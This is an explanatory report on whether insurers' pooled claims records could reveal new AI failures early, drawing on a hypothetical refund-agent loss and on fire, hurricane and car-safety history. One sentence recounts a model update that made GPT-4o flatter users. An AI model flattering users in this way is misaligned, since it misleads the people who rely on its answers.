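# Insurance claims data as an early warning of AI harms

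## How a loss becomes an insurance record

Insurance claims data are insurers' records of the losses that people and companies ask them to pay for. They show when each loss happened, what caused it, what kind of harm it did and how much it cost. Insurers collect these records to set prices and to make sure they hold enough money to pay what they owe. Others have sometimes used them to find hazards. Anesthesiologists, for instance, used insurers' malpractice files to develop new safety measures. It is an open question whether claims records pooled across many insurers would reveal a new kind of AI failure sooner than voluntary reports from companies and the public.

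The question matters because one defect can sit in hundreds of firms at once. Most companies that use AI build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that they rent from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 80% of deployments depend on just three such developers, so a flaw in one developer's model could spread quickly to the applications built on it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering and withdrew the change a week later, after many users found it sycophantic. Most application builders keep a backup from another developer, which helps when a model goes down. It helps much less when the model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, which is how AI agents often fail. Each firm then sees a few odd errors of its own and has no way of knowing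 that its competitors have them too. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance business, and the paper argues for building that market.)

### One loss from beginning to end

In a hypothetical case, an online furniture store uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds. On March 3 the developer of the underlying model releases an update, and the agent starts refunding purchases that are too old to return under the store's rules. On May 20 a bookkeeper reconciling the accounts finds 600 such refunds, worth $120,000. If nobody had checked, the store would have blamed the loss on an unusually high number of returns that spring, and there would be no record of an AI failure.

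The store now has to decide whether to tell its insurer. Its policy has a $25,000 deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. That leaves $95,000 to recover, which is enough to justify a claim. A smaller store with the same deductible and $8,000 of wrong refunds would recover nothing. A thousand such stores would together lose $8 million without filing any claims.

Some private settlements also keep losses out of the data. If the software vendor quietly reimburses the store, the insurer never hears of the loss. But an insurer that funds a settlement keeps a file on it, even when the public learns nothing. This gives claims data an advantage over the public record, which Trout and colleagues point out is incomplete because many AI cases end out of court.

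The store gives notice on June 4, and the insurer assigns an adjuster, the person who investigates claims. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society textbook on estimating unpaid claims, the adjuster first decides whether a valid policy covers the loss. The adjuster checks the policy's dates, limits, deductible and exclusions. If the policy excludes AI losses, the adjuster refuses the claim, and the insurer has little reason to find out what went wrong.

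If the claim goes forward, the adjuster gives it a cause code from the insurer's list. If the list has codes for employee error, fraud and computer failure but none for AI, the adjuster has to file the store's loss under one of those. An adjuster at another insurer may well choose a different code for an identical loss. Both insurers would have recorded the loss, but a search for AI failures would find neither file.

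*Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for actuaries, lists the contents of a typical claims database: identifiers for the policy, the claim and the claimant; the dates of the loss, the report and each later transaction; whether the claim is open or closed; the amounts paid and set aside; legal costs; and any money recovered. Further details are optional. Insurers can base prices only on facts they know before they sell a policy, so they have little commercial reason to record exactly how an AI agent misbehaved afterwards.

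The adjuster also sets a case reserve, an estimate of what the insurer will still have to pay on the claim. Reserves are useful for early warning because they exist long before the final payment, but they are rough. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's worked example, a car accident happens in November 2008, and the insurer hears of it in February 2009 and reserves $15,000. The insurer closes the claim in March 2010 after paying $26,000, reopens it ten months later, and finally closes it in March 2012 at a total cost of $49,000.

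Insurers also set reserves by different rules. Suppose a malpractice policy has a limit of $1 million, and a lawyer estimates an 80% chance that the insurer will pay nothing on a claim and a 20% chance that it will pay the full limit. Some insurers would reserve $0, the most likely outcome. Others would reserve $200,000, the expected value, and others the full $1 million. Adding up reserves from several insurers therefore mixes figures calculated in different ways.

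The furniture store's insurer hires a forensic firm, which traces the refunds to the March 3 update. If anyone learns the real cause of a loss, they learn it at this step, and that depends on whether the store kept logs and whether lawyers let the firm share its findings. Trout (2026) recounts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have sometimes stopped forensic firms from sharing their findings even with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. In this invented case, nobody interferes. The insurer pays $95,000 in November, decides not to try to recover the money from the model's developer, and closes the claim in January. The closed file is the most complete account of the failure that will ever exist, but it isn't finished until ten months after the failure began.

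Finally, the insurer sends its record to a pool. In the United States, bodies such as the Insurance Services Office and the Highway Loss Data Institute, which covers cars, already combine records from many insurers. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, calls a group that gathers loss statistics for its member companies an "advisory organization." An analyst at such a body could notice that forty stores with different insurers lost money on refunds in the same spring. But to connect those losses to one update, the analyst needs records that show what the losses have in common, such as the model's name and version. Werner and Modlin's typical database has no field for that. It does have an event identifier, which insurers use to tie claims to one hurricane and could equally use to tie them to one software update. But someone has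 to know that the update was an event before they can fill it in. Trout and colleagues want AI loss records to include the foundation model, the product version, the root cause and any forensic data.

### Whose loss, and which date

The store's claim is a first-party claim, meaning that the policyholder lost its own money and asks its own insurer to cover the loss. Liability cover, also called third-party cover, is for harm to other people. If the agent had instead promised refunds that the store would not honor, and customers had sued, their demands would have fallen under the store's liability policy. Something like this happened to Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy that a tribunal made the airline honor. The same software fault can thus produce both kinds of claim, handled by different departments of one insurer or by different insurers. A first-party claim can also arrive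 sooner, because it can start once the firm notices its loss, while a liability claim starts only after an outsider notices the harm, blames the firm and demands payment.

Liability policies differ in the date that counts. Under an occurrence policy the insurer covers harm that happens during the policy period, however late the demand arrives. Under a claims-made policy it covers demands that arrive during the policy period, even for somewhat older harm, back to a date written into the contract. Werner and Modlin set this out in a simple notation. Let L(y, d) be the losses that claimants report in year y from events d years earlier. Then the two kinds of policy for 2026 cover

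- occurrence: L(2026, 0) + L(2027, 1) + L(2028, 2) + …
- claims-made: L(2026, 0) + L(2026, 1) + L(2026, 2) + …

A jump in claims under 2026 claims-made policies may come from failures in 2024 or 2025, so an analyst has to sort the records by date of loss to see when the failures began.

Insurers invented claims-made cover because slow claims had hurt them. In the 1960s and 1970s, professional liability insurers took years to realize that claims were becoming more frequent and more expensive, because a doctor's mistake might cause no recognizable symptoms for years. They found out late even though they had their own money at stake and their own files to examine. Claims-made cover fixed their pricing problem, since the insurer knows by the end of the year how many claims it must pay. It does not reveal hidden harm any sooner, though it may speed up reporting a little. Big I's *Avoiding Late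 Notice Claim Denials in Claims-Made Professional Liability Claims* quotes an expert who says most such policies now also require the policyholder to report the claim within a set time. A policyholder who reports late may get nothing, which is another way a loss can drop out of the record.

### Frequency, severity and exposure

A count of claims means little by itself. If claims about AI agents double in a year in which the number of agents also doubles, the agents are no more dangerous than before. Actuaries therefore divide by exposure, the amount of insured activity that could produce claims:

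- claim frequency = number of claims ÷ exposure
- severity = total losses ÷ number of claims

In Werner and Modlin's example, 100,000 claims on 2,000,000 insured units give a frequency of 5%. If those claims cost $300 million in total, the severity is $3,000. Multiplying frequency by severity gives an average loss of $150 per insured unit. If AI systems began to fail in a new way, many small mistaken refunds would raise the frequency, while one agent that wipes a company's database might raise only the severity.

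According to the NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025), US insurers had 4,368,614 cyber policies in force in 2024 and received nearly 50,000 claims, or about 1.1 per hundred policies. Claims rose almost 40% from the previous year while the number of policies barely changed, so policy growth cannot explain the increase. However, the number of policies is a crude measure of exposure, since one policy may cover a dentist's office and another a bank.

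The right unit of exposure is harder to find for AI. Product liability insurers have long faced a similar difficulty. They would naturally measure exposure by the number of products in use, but manufacturers know only how many they sold, so insurers use sales instead. Werner and Modlin remark that sales work better as a measure for cups of coffee than for lawnmowers. Neither measure suits an AI agent well, because a store can run ten conversations a day or ten thousand through one subscription. Model developers have the usage figures, so Trout and colleagues urge insurers to seek partnerships with them.

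### Why recent months look too good

At any moment, some losses have happened that no insurer has heard about yet. Actuaries call them incurred but not reported (IBNR). They always make the latest period look better than it was, and that is where a new hazard would first appear.

Suppose insurers learn of 30% of refund losses by the end of the month in which they happen, 60% a month later, 80% after two months and all of them after three. Losses run at 100 a month until June, when a bad update doubles them. On June 30 the pooled file looks like this:

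| Month of loss | Losses that happened | Losses on file on June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| March | 100 | 100 |
| April | 100 | 80 |
| May | 100 | 60 |
| June | 200 | 60 |

Although the hazard has doubled, recorded claims appear to have fallen and then leveled off. An actuary who knows the usual delays can correct for them. If 30% of claims have usually arrived by this point, 60 recorded claims imply a total of 200. But this correction relies on past experience of how fast such claims arrive, which doesn't exist for a new kind of failure.

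The share of claims not yet reported depends on the kind of insurance. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) uses the records of a European insurer that sold liability cover to private individuals. Of 176,671 claims from events between January 2000 and August 2004, 2,047 had not been reported to the insurer by the end of that period, a little over 1%. The share would be much higher for events in the final weeks, because a claim from late August 2004 had had only a few days to arrive, while one from 2000 had had four years.

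Reporting delays are a problem even when the cause of the losses is obvious. *Modelling the occurrence and reporting dynamics of weather-related home insurance claims* (2026) tests a model that predicts how many home insurance claims are still to be reported, including in the weeks after a storm in February 2022, when many were outstanding. The model overestimated the number of claims from February 18, and the error carried into its forecasts for later reporting dates.

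Cost figures, like claim counts, arrive late, because insurers revise their reserves. In 2024, insurers raised their estimates for past claims in a broad US category of liability insurance that includes professional errors and cyber cover. The increase was the largest in any single category since the 2008 financial crisis (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2025).

### Claims, incident reports and near misses

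An incident report is an account of a failure or harm that someone sends to a database or an authority, whether or not anyone wants money. It doesn't require an insurance policy or a loss above a deductible. The Air Canada ruling put an AI failure on the public record, but the airline probably had nothing to claim, because a fare discount is much smaller than a large company's usual deductible. A customer of the furniture store could have reported a suspicious refund in March, two months before the bookkeeper found anything. However, nobody has to send an incident report or check it, whereas an insurer about to pay $95,000 has good reason to check the claim.

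A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. If a clerk had stopped the agent's first wrong refund before the money left, that might have exposed the fault on March 3, but there would have been no loss and so no claim. Claims data will almost never include near misses. Voluntary reports may not include many either. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will volunteer the ones that could hurt their reputation, and think the law will have to require some disclosure.

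Whether claims data gave a useful warning in a particular case comes down to four tests.

1. Did the data capture the harm? The furniture store's loss is on file. The thousand smaller stores' losses are not.
2. Did the data identify the cause? A payment coded as "computer failure" records that money was lost and gives no hint that a model update was to blame.
3. How soon? The clock starts with the first harm and stops when somebody could have recognized the pattern, which may be long before the last file closes.
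4. Did anyone able to act do so? An insurer can raise its prices, stop covering refund agents, or insist that a person approve each refund. Only the developer can repair the model, and the developer may not be the insurer's customer.

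## Fire insurers and building codes

In 1835, mill owners founded New England's first factory mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. The mill owners therefore paid for the fires and could also remove the hazards that caused them.

### From mill inspections to testing laboratories

Zachariah Allen, who owned a woolen mill in Providence, Rhode Island, had installed fire doors and sprinklers when few other mills had them. Insurers were then raising rates for every mill owner, regardless of past losses, according to the Hagley business history museum's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*. Allen asked for a lower premium, and his insurer refused. He then recruited other mill owners who shared his approach to preventing losses, according to FM's *Our history*, the official account of the company that descends from Allen's. The Rhode Island Department of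 Business Regulation's *Report on Examination* (2024) dates the incorporation of the first mutual, Manufacturers Mutual, to 1835.

The mutuals accepted only factories they considered good risks, and they returned any unspent premium at the end of each policy term, according to the trade publication Insurance Business. An owner who prevented a fire therefore saved money for the whole group. Company executives inspected the mills themselves at first, and full-time engineers took over as membership grew. According to the biographical article *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, what these inspectors learned about the causes of fires led to the Factory Mutual Laboratories, which opened in 1886 to test sprinklers and other equipment.

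The number of fires the inspections prevented is hard to estimate, because a company that turns away dangerous mills will have low losses even if its inspections achieve nothing. But the mutuals could enforce their standard without waiting for a law, because mill owners had to meet it before they could join.

Electricity then brought a hazard that insurers had little experience with, and in 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with it, as Trout and colleagues recount. Engineers in a laboratory can overheat a type of wire and reject it before it has caused enough fires to stand out in claims data.

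Two years later, fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes fire safety codes. The date comes from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The NFPA soon had members from outside insurance. Its 1905 membership list, reproduced in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 38* (2011), includes the national associations of architects and mechanical engineers alongside the factory mutuals' inspection bureau and many local boards of underwriters.

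### Model codes and grades for towns

A model code is a text that a city or state can copy into its own law, and it has no legal force until one does. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, published the first American model building code in 1905, according to *Fire Protection History-Part 118* (Building Code Resource Library, 2013). That edition was for large cities. A version for small towns and villages followed in 1914 (Schulte, 2011, *Fire Protection History-Part 44*). The NFPA passed a resolution on the code's adoption as late as 1918 (Schulte, 2013, *Fire Protection History-Part 187*).

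The insurers also contributed to the federal government's advice on building codes. The National Board's consulting engineer chaired the committee that produced the US Department of Commerce's *Recommended Practice for Arrangement of Building Codes* when it was published in 1925.

The Board graded towns to give them a reason to act. Its engineers surveyed each city's water supply, fire department, alarm system and risk of conflagration (a fire that spreads from block to block), according to the Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History-Part 173* (2013). A poor grade could raise premiums for every property owner in town. The Board wrote to the NFPA about a grading standard in 1902 but did not adopt the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *Standard schedule for grading cities and towns of the United States* until December 1916. Schulte transcribes the 1902 letter in *Fire Protection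 History-Part 199* (2013).

Insurers still use grades of this kind, and Trout and colleagues want a similar grading schedule for AI agents. The Insurance Services Office, now part of the data company Verisk, scores communities from 1 (best) to 10 on their building codes and how well they enforce them. The Verisk paper *Florida's investment in building codes pays off* reports that the most common grade in Florida from 1995 to 2015 was 4. Local governments generally scored better on the strength of their codes than on enforcement.

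Pooled loss data played a smaller part than one might expect, and the clearest example of its use is in pricing. A rating schedule published by the National Board in 1915, and listed in The Online Books Page's *More about National Board of Fire Underwriters*, was meant to measure the cost of fire insurance from "combined experience averages." Such averages can show that one class of building burns more often than another, but they can't show which wire or door failed. The town grades came from engineers' surveys, and the product standards came from laboratory tests.

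Great fires and public pressure also led to rules. The 1905 code appeared a year after a fire destroyed much of central Baltimore. A spokesman for the National Board later said the board had drafted safety rules for existing buildings "to satisfy the public's demand."

FireRescue1, a news site for firefighters, credits the Board with reducing the number of conflagrations in American cities. That may be right, but water mains, fire engines and building materials also changed over the same decades, so the decline alone doesn't show how much the Board contributed.

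### What adjusters' files revealed after Hurricane Charley

Hurricanes allow a better test, because one storm hits old and new houses on the same day. They also expose a weakness of claims data. Before Hurricane Andrew in August 1992, South Florida had gone 27 years without a severe hurricane, according to *The Case for Preserving Florida's Building Code System* (2023) by FLASH, a nonprofit that promotes safer homes. Builders put up hundreds of thousands of houses there during a boom that began in the 1970s, and any vulnerability to wind in those houses produced few claims until a severe storm hit them all at once.

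Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes, damaged about 100,000 more and put 11 insurers out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*. Most of Florida's coastal counties introduced stricter, engineering-based wind rules in 1995. The statewide code took effect in March 2002, according to FEMA's *Hurricane Charley in Florida* (2005).

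Hurricane Charley struck southwest Florida in August 2004 with the strongest winds to hit the US mainland since Andrew. The Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS), a research body that property insurers fund, obtained one insurer's records for all 5,636 of its policies around Punta Gorda and Port Charlotte. Of these policies, 37% had claims. Malik and Brown, in *Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety FORTIFIED HOME*, report that claims were 60% less frequent for houses built after 1996 than for older ones. The average claim was $14 per square foot for the newer houses and $24 for the older ones.

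That is a 42% fall in severity, the figure that Claims Journal's *Stronger Building Codes Make Communities More Resilient* (2015) also gives. (Insurance Journal's *10 Years After Hurricane Charley* (2014) has frequency down 40% and severity down 60%, which doesn't fit the dollar amounts.)

Because the study had data on one insurer's whole exposure, it could calculate claim frequency. It also covered a small area, so the houses faced roughly similar winds. But it compared houses by year of construction, and newer houses have newer roofs, so some of the difference may come from roof age. Malik and Brown both worked for IBHS, which promotes stronger building standards.

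The Institute also read 270 randomly chosen closed claim files. Insurers had paid for roof damage in more than 90% of them, and in 75% the house had also lost soffits, the panels that cover the underside of the eaves. According to Malik and Brown, after Andrew people had concentrated on roofs and gable walls that collapsed and had paid little attention to soffits. Once the wind removes a soffit, rain can blow into the attic, soak the insulation and bring down the ceiling, so the family may have to move out of a house that looks almost undamaged from the street.

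Of the building cases, this one comes closest to what an AI claims pool would be for, because the claims files helped reveal a failure mode that experts had overlooked. This was possible because adjusters had recorded which part of each house failed. Engineers who inspected houses after the storms of 2004 and 2005 also saw this kind of water damage. In 2010 IBHS published Fortified, a program for strengthening existing houses, and its lowest level requires stronger soffits.

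Newer building rules were not always better. Dehring and Halek (2013), in *Coastal Building Codes and Hurricane Damage*, found that some coastal houses built after certain federal and state rule changes suffered more damage in Hurricane Charley than older houses in similar locations. The federal flood insurance program had allowed weaker foundations and lower floors than the county's earlier code.

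### Florida's statewide code

Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, estimated that Florida's new building code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72%. They used pooled data from the Insurance Services Office for 2001 to 2010. According to The Journalist's Resource, the 2017 version of their paper covered about 12.5% of Florida's homes and 593,663 claims worth more than $8 billion. The researchers added the wind speed and duration of 18 tropical cyclones so that they would not credit the code for low losses at houses that had missed the worst of a storm.

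The 72% reduction combines two effects. *Building for Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) explains that houses built under the new code suffered 53% less damage and their owners were also less likely to file a claim. If the two effects multiply, claims must have been about 40% less common.

Estimates of the code's value vary more. The 2017 version estimated that the code added $1.66 per square foot to construction costs, or $3,254 for an average new house, and that each extra dollar spent saved $2.37 over 50 years. The published version gives savings of $6 per dollar, with the cost recovered in about 8 years. Verisk reports a study that found savings of $4 per dollar and a recovery time of about 12 years. The savings exceed the added cost in all three, but anyone who cites a single ratio should say which estimate it comes from.

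Age is harder to control for than wind, because every house under the new code was less than ten years old during the study period. Wolf and Takeuchi, in *Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?*, addressed this by comparing houses built just before and just after the change. They identified damaged roofs without using claims. They looked for the blue tarps that homeowners often put over damaged roofs in satellite and drone images taken after Hurricane Irma in 2017, and added houses whose owners took out roofing permits within a year.

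In Lee County, Irma damaged 10.8% of the houses from the last years before the code and 4.7% of those from the first years after it, though the two groups were only about four years apart on average. The researchers also measured the damaged area of each roof. They compared houses within the same census block group (a small neighborhood) and allowed for a gradual effect of age, and still found a sudden drop of 27% to 45% in damage when the code changed. This is independent evidence supporting the claims studies. Tarps also appear on houses that claims data would miss because the owners had no insurance or the damage was below the deductible.

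### Alabama's Fortified houses

In Alabama, people built to the insurers' Fortified standard before most local governments required anything like it. A Fortified Roof has stronger nails, a sealed deck that keeps water out if the shingles blow away, and better protection at edges and vents. Fortified Gold adds stronger doors and windows and ties the roof to the walls and foundation. An independent evaluator checks each house.

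Hurricane Sally, in September 2020, was the first hurricane to hit a large number of these houses. Insurers soon told the Alabama Department of Insurance that Fortified roofs had done well, but the department could not publish most of their data because it was proprietary. In July 2024 the department used its legal powers to require policy and claims records from insurers, and it promised to keep their individual answers confidential. The department and the Center for Risk and Insurance Research published the results in May 2025 in *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally*, more than four years after individual insurers had seen the pattern.

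Eighty-six insurers responded, and 40,195 policies were suitable for study. Fortified houses tended to be in windier places, so the researchers matched each one with the nearest conventional house and kept only pairs within a quarter of a mile of each other. They also removed claims for fallen trees, which made up 46% of the total. Fortified construction isn't meant to stop a falling tree, and trees around older houses have had longer to grow, so including those claims could have made the newer houses look better than they were.

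The researchers ran the same comparison for houses under local building codes that copied the Fortified rules but left inspection to local officials. Claims fell as follows:

| Type of house | Claims from these houses | Claims from conventional neighbors | Fall in claim frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Roof | 75 of 1,558 | 277 of 1,558 | 73% |
| Local code similar to Roof | 761 of 6,411 | 1,149 of 6,411 | 34% |
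| Fortified Gold | 290 of 5,150 | 1,228 of 5,150 | 76% |
| Local code similar to Gold | 27 of 460 | 80 of 460 | 66% |

When Fortified houses did have claims, the average payment was also lower as a share of the house's value, by 15% for Roof and 24% for Gold.

The study doesn't control for age, although the department had asked insurers for the year of each house and roof. The oldest Fortified houses were about ten years old when Sally hit, and a new roof should hold better than an old one under any standard. The local-code houses provide a partial check because their roofs were also fairly new, with most of these codes dating from 2012 or later. Those with Roof-level rules still did much worse than Fortified Roof houses, so newness can't explain the whole 73%. The researchers suspect that stricter inspection made the difference, but they couldn't test this, and they don't know why the gap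 nearly disappears at the Gold level.

The department was also judging a program it had promoted and helped to pay for. In the foreword, the commissioner recalls wanting to "shout the good news from the rooftops." But the department required every insurer in the area to answer, so it could not pick only those with good results.

Even with legal powers, the department got less data than an early-warning system would need. It reduced the study area because some insurers would have had to collect part of the information by hand. Some insurers identified tree damage just by searching their files for the word "tree." Afterwards the researchers wished they had asked when each policyholder filed the claim, and whether the roof had failed or water had entered the house. Without those details they could not measure how quickly the pattern emerged or look for another overlooked weakness like the soffits.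 Deductibles, which averaged about $7,400 on each paid claim, also kept smaller losses out of the data.

Lars Powell, who led the research, said in a statement from the Oklahoma Insurance Department that perhaps the most important finding was that the claims matched laboratory tests and computer models. Engineers had already designed the standard, and the claims confirmed that it worked.

### How long the rules took

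Insurers mostly acted after disasters, and they acted to protect themselves. The mutuals refused to insure mills that seemed likely to burn. Scientific American's *Hurricane-Resistant Building Code Helped Protect Alabama from Sally's Winds* reports that private insurers stopped selling wind cover in southern Alabama after Hurricane Ivan hit the state in 2004. Both decisions left the owners most at risk to find cover elsewhere or go without. CSIS also worries that insurers who set safety standards are not accountable to voters and need to consider only their own losses.

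CSIS replies that legislation is often politically impossible or out of date by the time it passes, while insurers can impose conditions on the people they cover. Disputes over building codes give this some support. David Wolf recalls in Kobe University's *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (2026) that Florida's codes were "highly contentious at the time." According to Malik and Brown, opposition from the construction industry helped defeat a stronger statewide code in Mississippi.

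Alabama had no mandatory statewide code when they wrote, but insurance discounts helped to spread the Fortified building standard. By 2025 the state had more than 53,000 Fortified houses, and grants had paid for only about 8,700 of them. State law has required insurers to offer such discounts since 2009, and they now range from 20% to 50% of the wind part of the premium. So insurance pricing did help to strengthen houses that no building code covered, but only after the legislature had intervened in the pricing.

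CSIS also writes that state and local governments almost always adopt the model codes, because insurers reward them for it. Malik and Brown found that many hurricane-prone states had resisted adopting and enforcing modern codes. The dates don't suggest great speed either:

| Starting point | Result | Delay | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to grade towns, 1902 | National grading schedule, 1916 | 14 years | No |
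| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | Wind rules in most of Florida's coastal counties, 1995 | About 3 years | Yes |
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | Florida's statewide code, 2002 | 9½ years | Yes |
| Hurricane Charley, 2004 | Fortified guidance that covers soffits, 2010 | About 6 years | No |
| Hurricane Ivan, 2004 | First local codes in Alabama similar to Fortified, 2012 | About 8 years | Yes |

Analyzing the claims took little of this time, since IBHS had finished its Charley study by 2005, within about a year of the storm. Delay matters less with houses than it would with AI. A house with weak soffits in 2004 would probably still have them in 2010, so the guidance was still useful when it came out. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so a warning that took six years would probably concern a model that nobody used any more.

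## Pooled motor claims and vehicle design

American car insurers routinely send policy and claims data to the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a nonprofit that publishes insurance losses by make and model. Participating insurers hold more than 85% of the US market for private passenger vehicles, according to IIHS's *Auto insurance*. The database covers vehicles from motorcycles to large cargo vans, but only those insured for personal use, so it leaves out commercial fleets such as driverless taxis.

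IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is HLDI's sister organization. It crashes cars in a laboratory, tests their brakes on a track and publishes ratings for buyers. IBHS, which studied Hurricane Charley, is a separate institute. Insurers pay for both IIHS and HLDI, and IIHS's *Member groups* lists them, from Allstate and Chubb to small regional companies. Insurers benefit when crashes are fewer and cheaper. Members also get access to the pooled data, which gives them a reason to join.

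### From a claim to a rate

Every modern car has a vehicle identification number (VIN), a 17-character code that is unique to that car and encodes its make, model and model year. Insurers record the VIN when they sell a policy and again when they receive a claim, so HLDI can count the cars that didn't crash as well as those that did. To do the same for AI, insurers would have to record the model and version on both policies and claims.

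A VIN is less helpful for identifying optional equipment. HLDI's *Volvo City Safety loss experience* (2015) notes that the database could not identify which cars had optional crash-avoidance features. HLDI can study such features only if the carmaker lists the cars that have them. If a feature is standard on a model, the model name is enough to identify the cars that have it. *AEB Real World Validation Using UK Motor Insurance Claims Data*, a British study of automatic braking, notes that Volvo's system was easy to study because it was standard.

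HLDI measures exposure in insured vehicle-years. One car insured for a year counts as one vehicle-year, and so do two cars insured for six months each. Unlike a count of cars sold, this measure leaves out scrapped cars. It doesn't account for how far people drive, and HLDI suspects that some convertibles and sports cars have few claims because their owners drive them less.

Teenagers crash more than their parents do, and city drivers crash more than rural ones, so a raw comparison of two models would partly compare their owners. HLDI adjusts for this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. In simplified form, the model is

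log(claims ÷ vehicle-years) = baseline + vehicle + driver's age + place + …

The other terms include the driver's sex and marital status, the calendar year, the model year and whether the insurer classes the policy as high-risk. Because the model works with logarithms, each factor multiplies the claim frequency. In the 2015 Volvo study, drivers aged 15 to 19 had 38% more claims for damage to other people's property than drivers in their forties. Cars kept in the least densely populated areas had 40% fewer than cars in the densest areas.

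In a worked example from the same study, Volvo's XC60 had 2.8 such claims per 100 vehicle-years, and the regression gave the BMW X5 a coefficient of 0.2610 relative to the XC60. Since e^0.2610 is about 1.30, the X5 would have had about 3.6 claims per 100 vehicle-years with the same mix of drivers and places. The regression adjusts only for what insurers record. If cautious people prefer Volvos for reasons unrelated to age or address, the estimate for the car will include the effect of their caution.

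### Volvo's automatic brake

Volvo began selling the XC60, a midsize luxury SUV, in the United States in February 2009. Every XC60 came with City Safety, a system that used a laser sensor in the windshield to detect vehicles ahead. It applied the brakes if the car was about to hit one and the driver didn't react. The system worked only at speeds up to 19 mph and the sensor had a range of only 18 feet, so it was mainly useful in slow traffic.

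HLDI published an earlier claims study in 2009 of a crash-avoidance system that combined a collision warning with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. HLDI found that the system reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 8%. The City Safety study followed in June 2011 and used claims from 2009 and 2010. IIHS (2012) attached it to a letter to federal regulators.

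The most relevant claims were for property damage liability, which pays for damage a driver causes to someone else's vehicle or other property. Running into the car in front usually leads to one of these claims. The XC60 had 260 of them in 11,641 vehicle-years, or 2.2 per 100. That was 27% below the adjusted figure for other midsize luxury SUVs (95% confidence interval 24% to 29%). The XC60 also had 19% fewer claims than other Volvos, which should attract similar buyers (interval 14% to 24%).

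HLDI repeated the study twice as more claims came in. Collision coverage, in the table below, pays for damage to the insured car, and bodily injury liability pays for injuries the driver causes to other people.

| XC60 claim frequency compared with other midsize luxury SUVs | 2011 study | 2012 study | 2015 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage liability | −27% | −15% | −14% |
| Collision | −22% | −20% | −21% |
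| Bodily injury liability | −51% | −33% | −28% |

The main estimate fell by almost half within about a year. HLDI attributes the changes to the small number of claims in the earlier studies, and the first injury estimate was based on only ten XC60 claims. But the interval of 24% to 29% was supposed to account for the small number of claims, and 14% is far outside it.

The interval was too narrow because HLDI compared the XC60 with 22 other models and averaged the results as if each comparison were independent. Every comparison used the same 260 XC60 claims, so if Volvo drivers had been lucky in those two years, all 22 results would have been wrong in the same direction. A count of 260 can easily be 12% too high or too low by chance. Allowing for that alone widens the interval to roughly 17% to 35%, which still excludes 14%, so chance may not be the whole explanation. The later studies also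 included newer cars, and by 2015 HLDI had dropped hybrids from the comparison group.

Anyone watching a claims pool for new hazards would work with counts about this small. If their intervals are too narrow, they will get false alarms.

Another early finding disappeared as more claims came in. In 2011 the average property damage claim against an XC60 driver cost 10% more than for comparable SUVs. HLDI's Matthew Moore, in a press release reposted by Insurance-Canada.ca (2011), called the higher payouts "a sign that City Safety works." He reasoned that the system prevented cheap fender-benders, leaving the more expensive claims. By 2015 HLDI had nearly 14 times as many XC60 claims, and the average claim cost 7% less than for comparable SUVs. The largest reduction was in claims of $7,000 or more. Moore's explanation was plausible, but the 2011 difference was probably due to chance.

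City Safety very likely prevented crashes. The number of claims fell in all three studies, and Volvo's S60 sedan, which got the system a year later, had 15% fewer property damage claims than its rivals. The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The XC60's advantage over other Volvos was only 7% in the 2015 study. HLDI writes that nearly every measure also favored the two models over other Volvos, and it names two exceptions, neither statistically significant. Its appendix contains a third exception, which is significant. The S60 had 9% more collision claims than other Volvos.

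### From claims studies to a federal rule

In 2012 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, was developing tests for automatic brakes. One proposed test required a car approaching a stationary dummy vehicle at 25 mph to slow by at least 9.8 mph before hitting it. IIHS ran this test on three cars whose braking systems HLDI had studied. The Mercedes slowed by about 13 mph on average and passed. The Volvo, which had a more elaborate system than City Safety alone, and the Acura slowed by only about 6 mph and failed.

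Yet HLDI had found that optional braking systems from all three makers reduced property damage claims by 10% to 14%. IIHS therefore asked NHTSA not to set a standard that would exclude systems already preventing crashes on real roads. These motor claims gave regulators information they would not have gotten from the track test, whereas claims from Fortified houses in Alabama had only confirmed what engineers expected from laboratory tests. IIHS also acknowledged that some newer systems did better on the track, but that nobody had yet estimated how many crashes they prevented.

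IIHS then used its ratings to encourage carmakers to install automatic brakes. It added crash prevention to the requirements for its 2014 Top Safety Pick Plus award, with braking tests at 12 and 25 mph. According to Volvo Cars, IIHS tested 74 midsize cars and SUVs, and City Safety was the only low-speed system that came standard. In March 2016, twenty carmakers promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022.

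A binding rule took longer. Congress ordered one in November 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. It requires new cars to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, to brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with another vehicle is imminent, and to detect pedestrians in the dark (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

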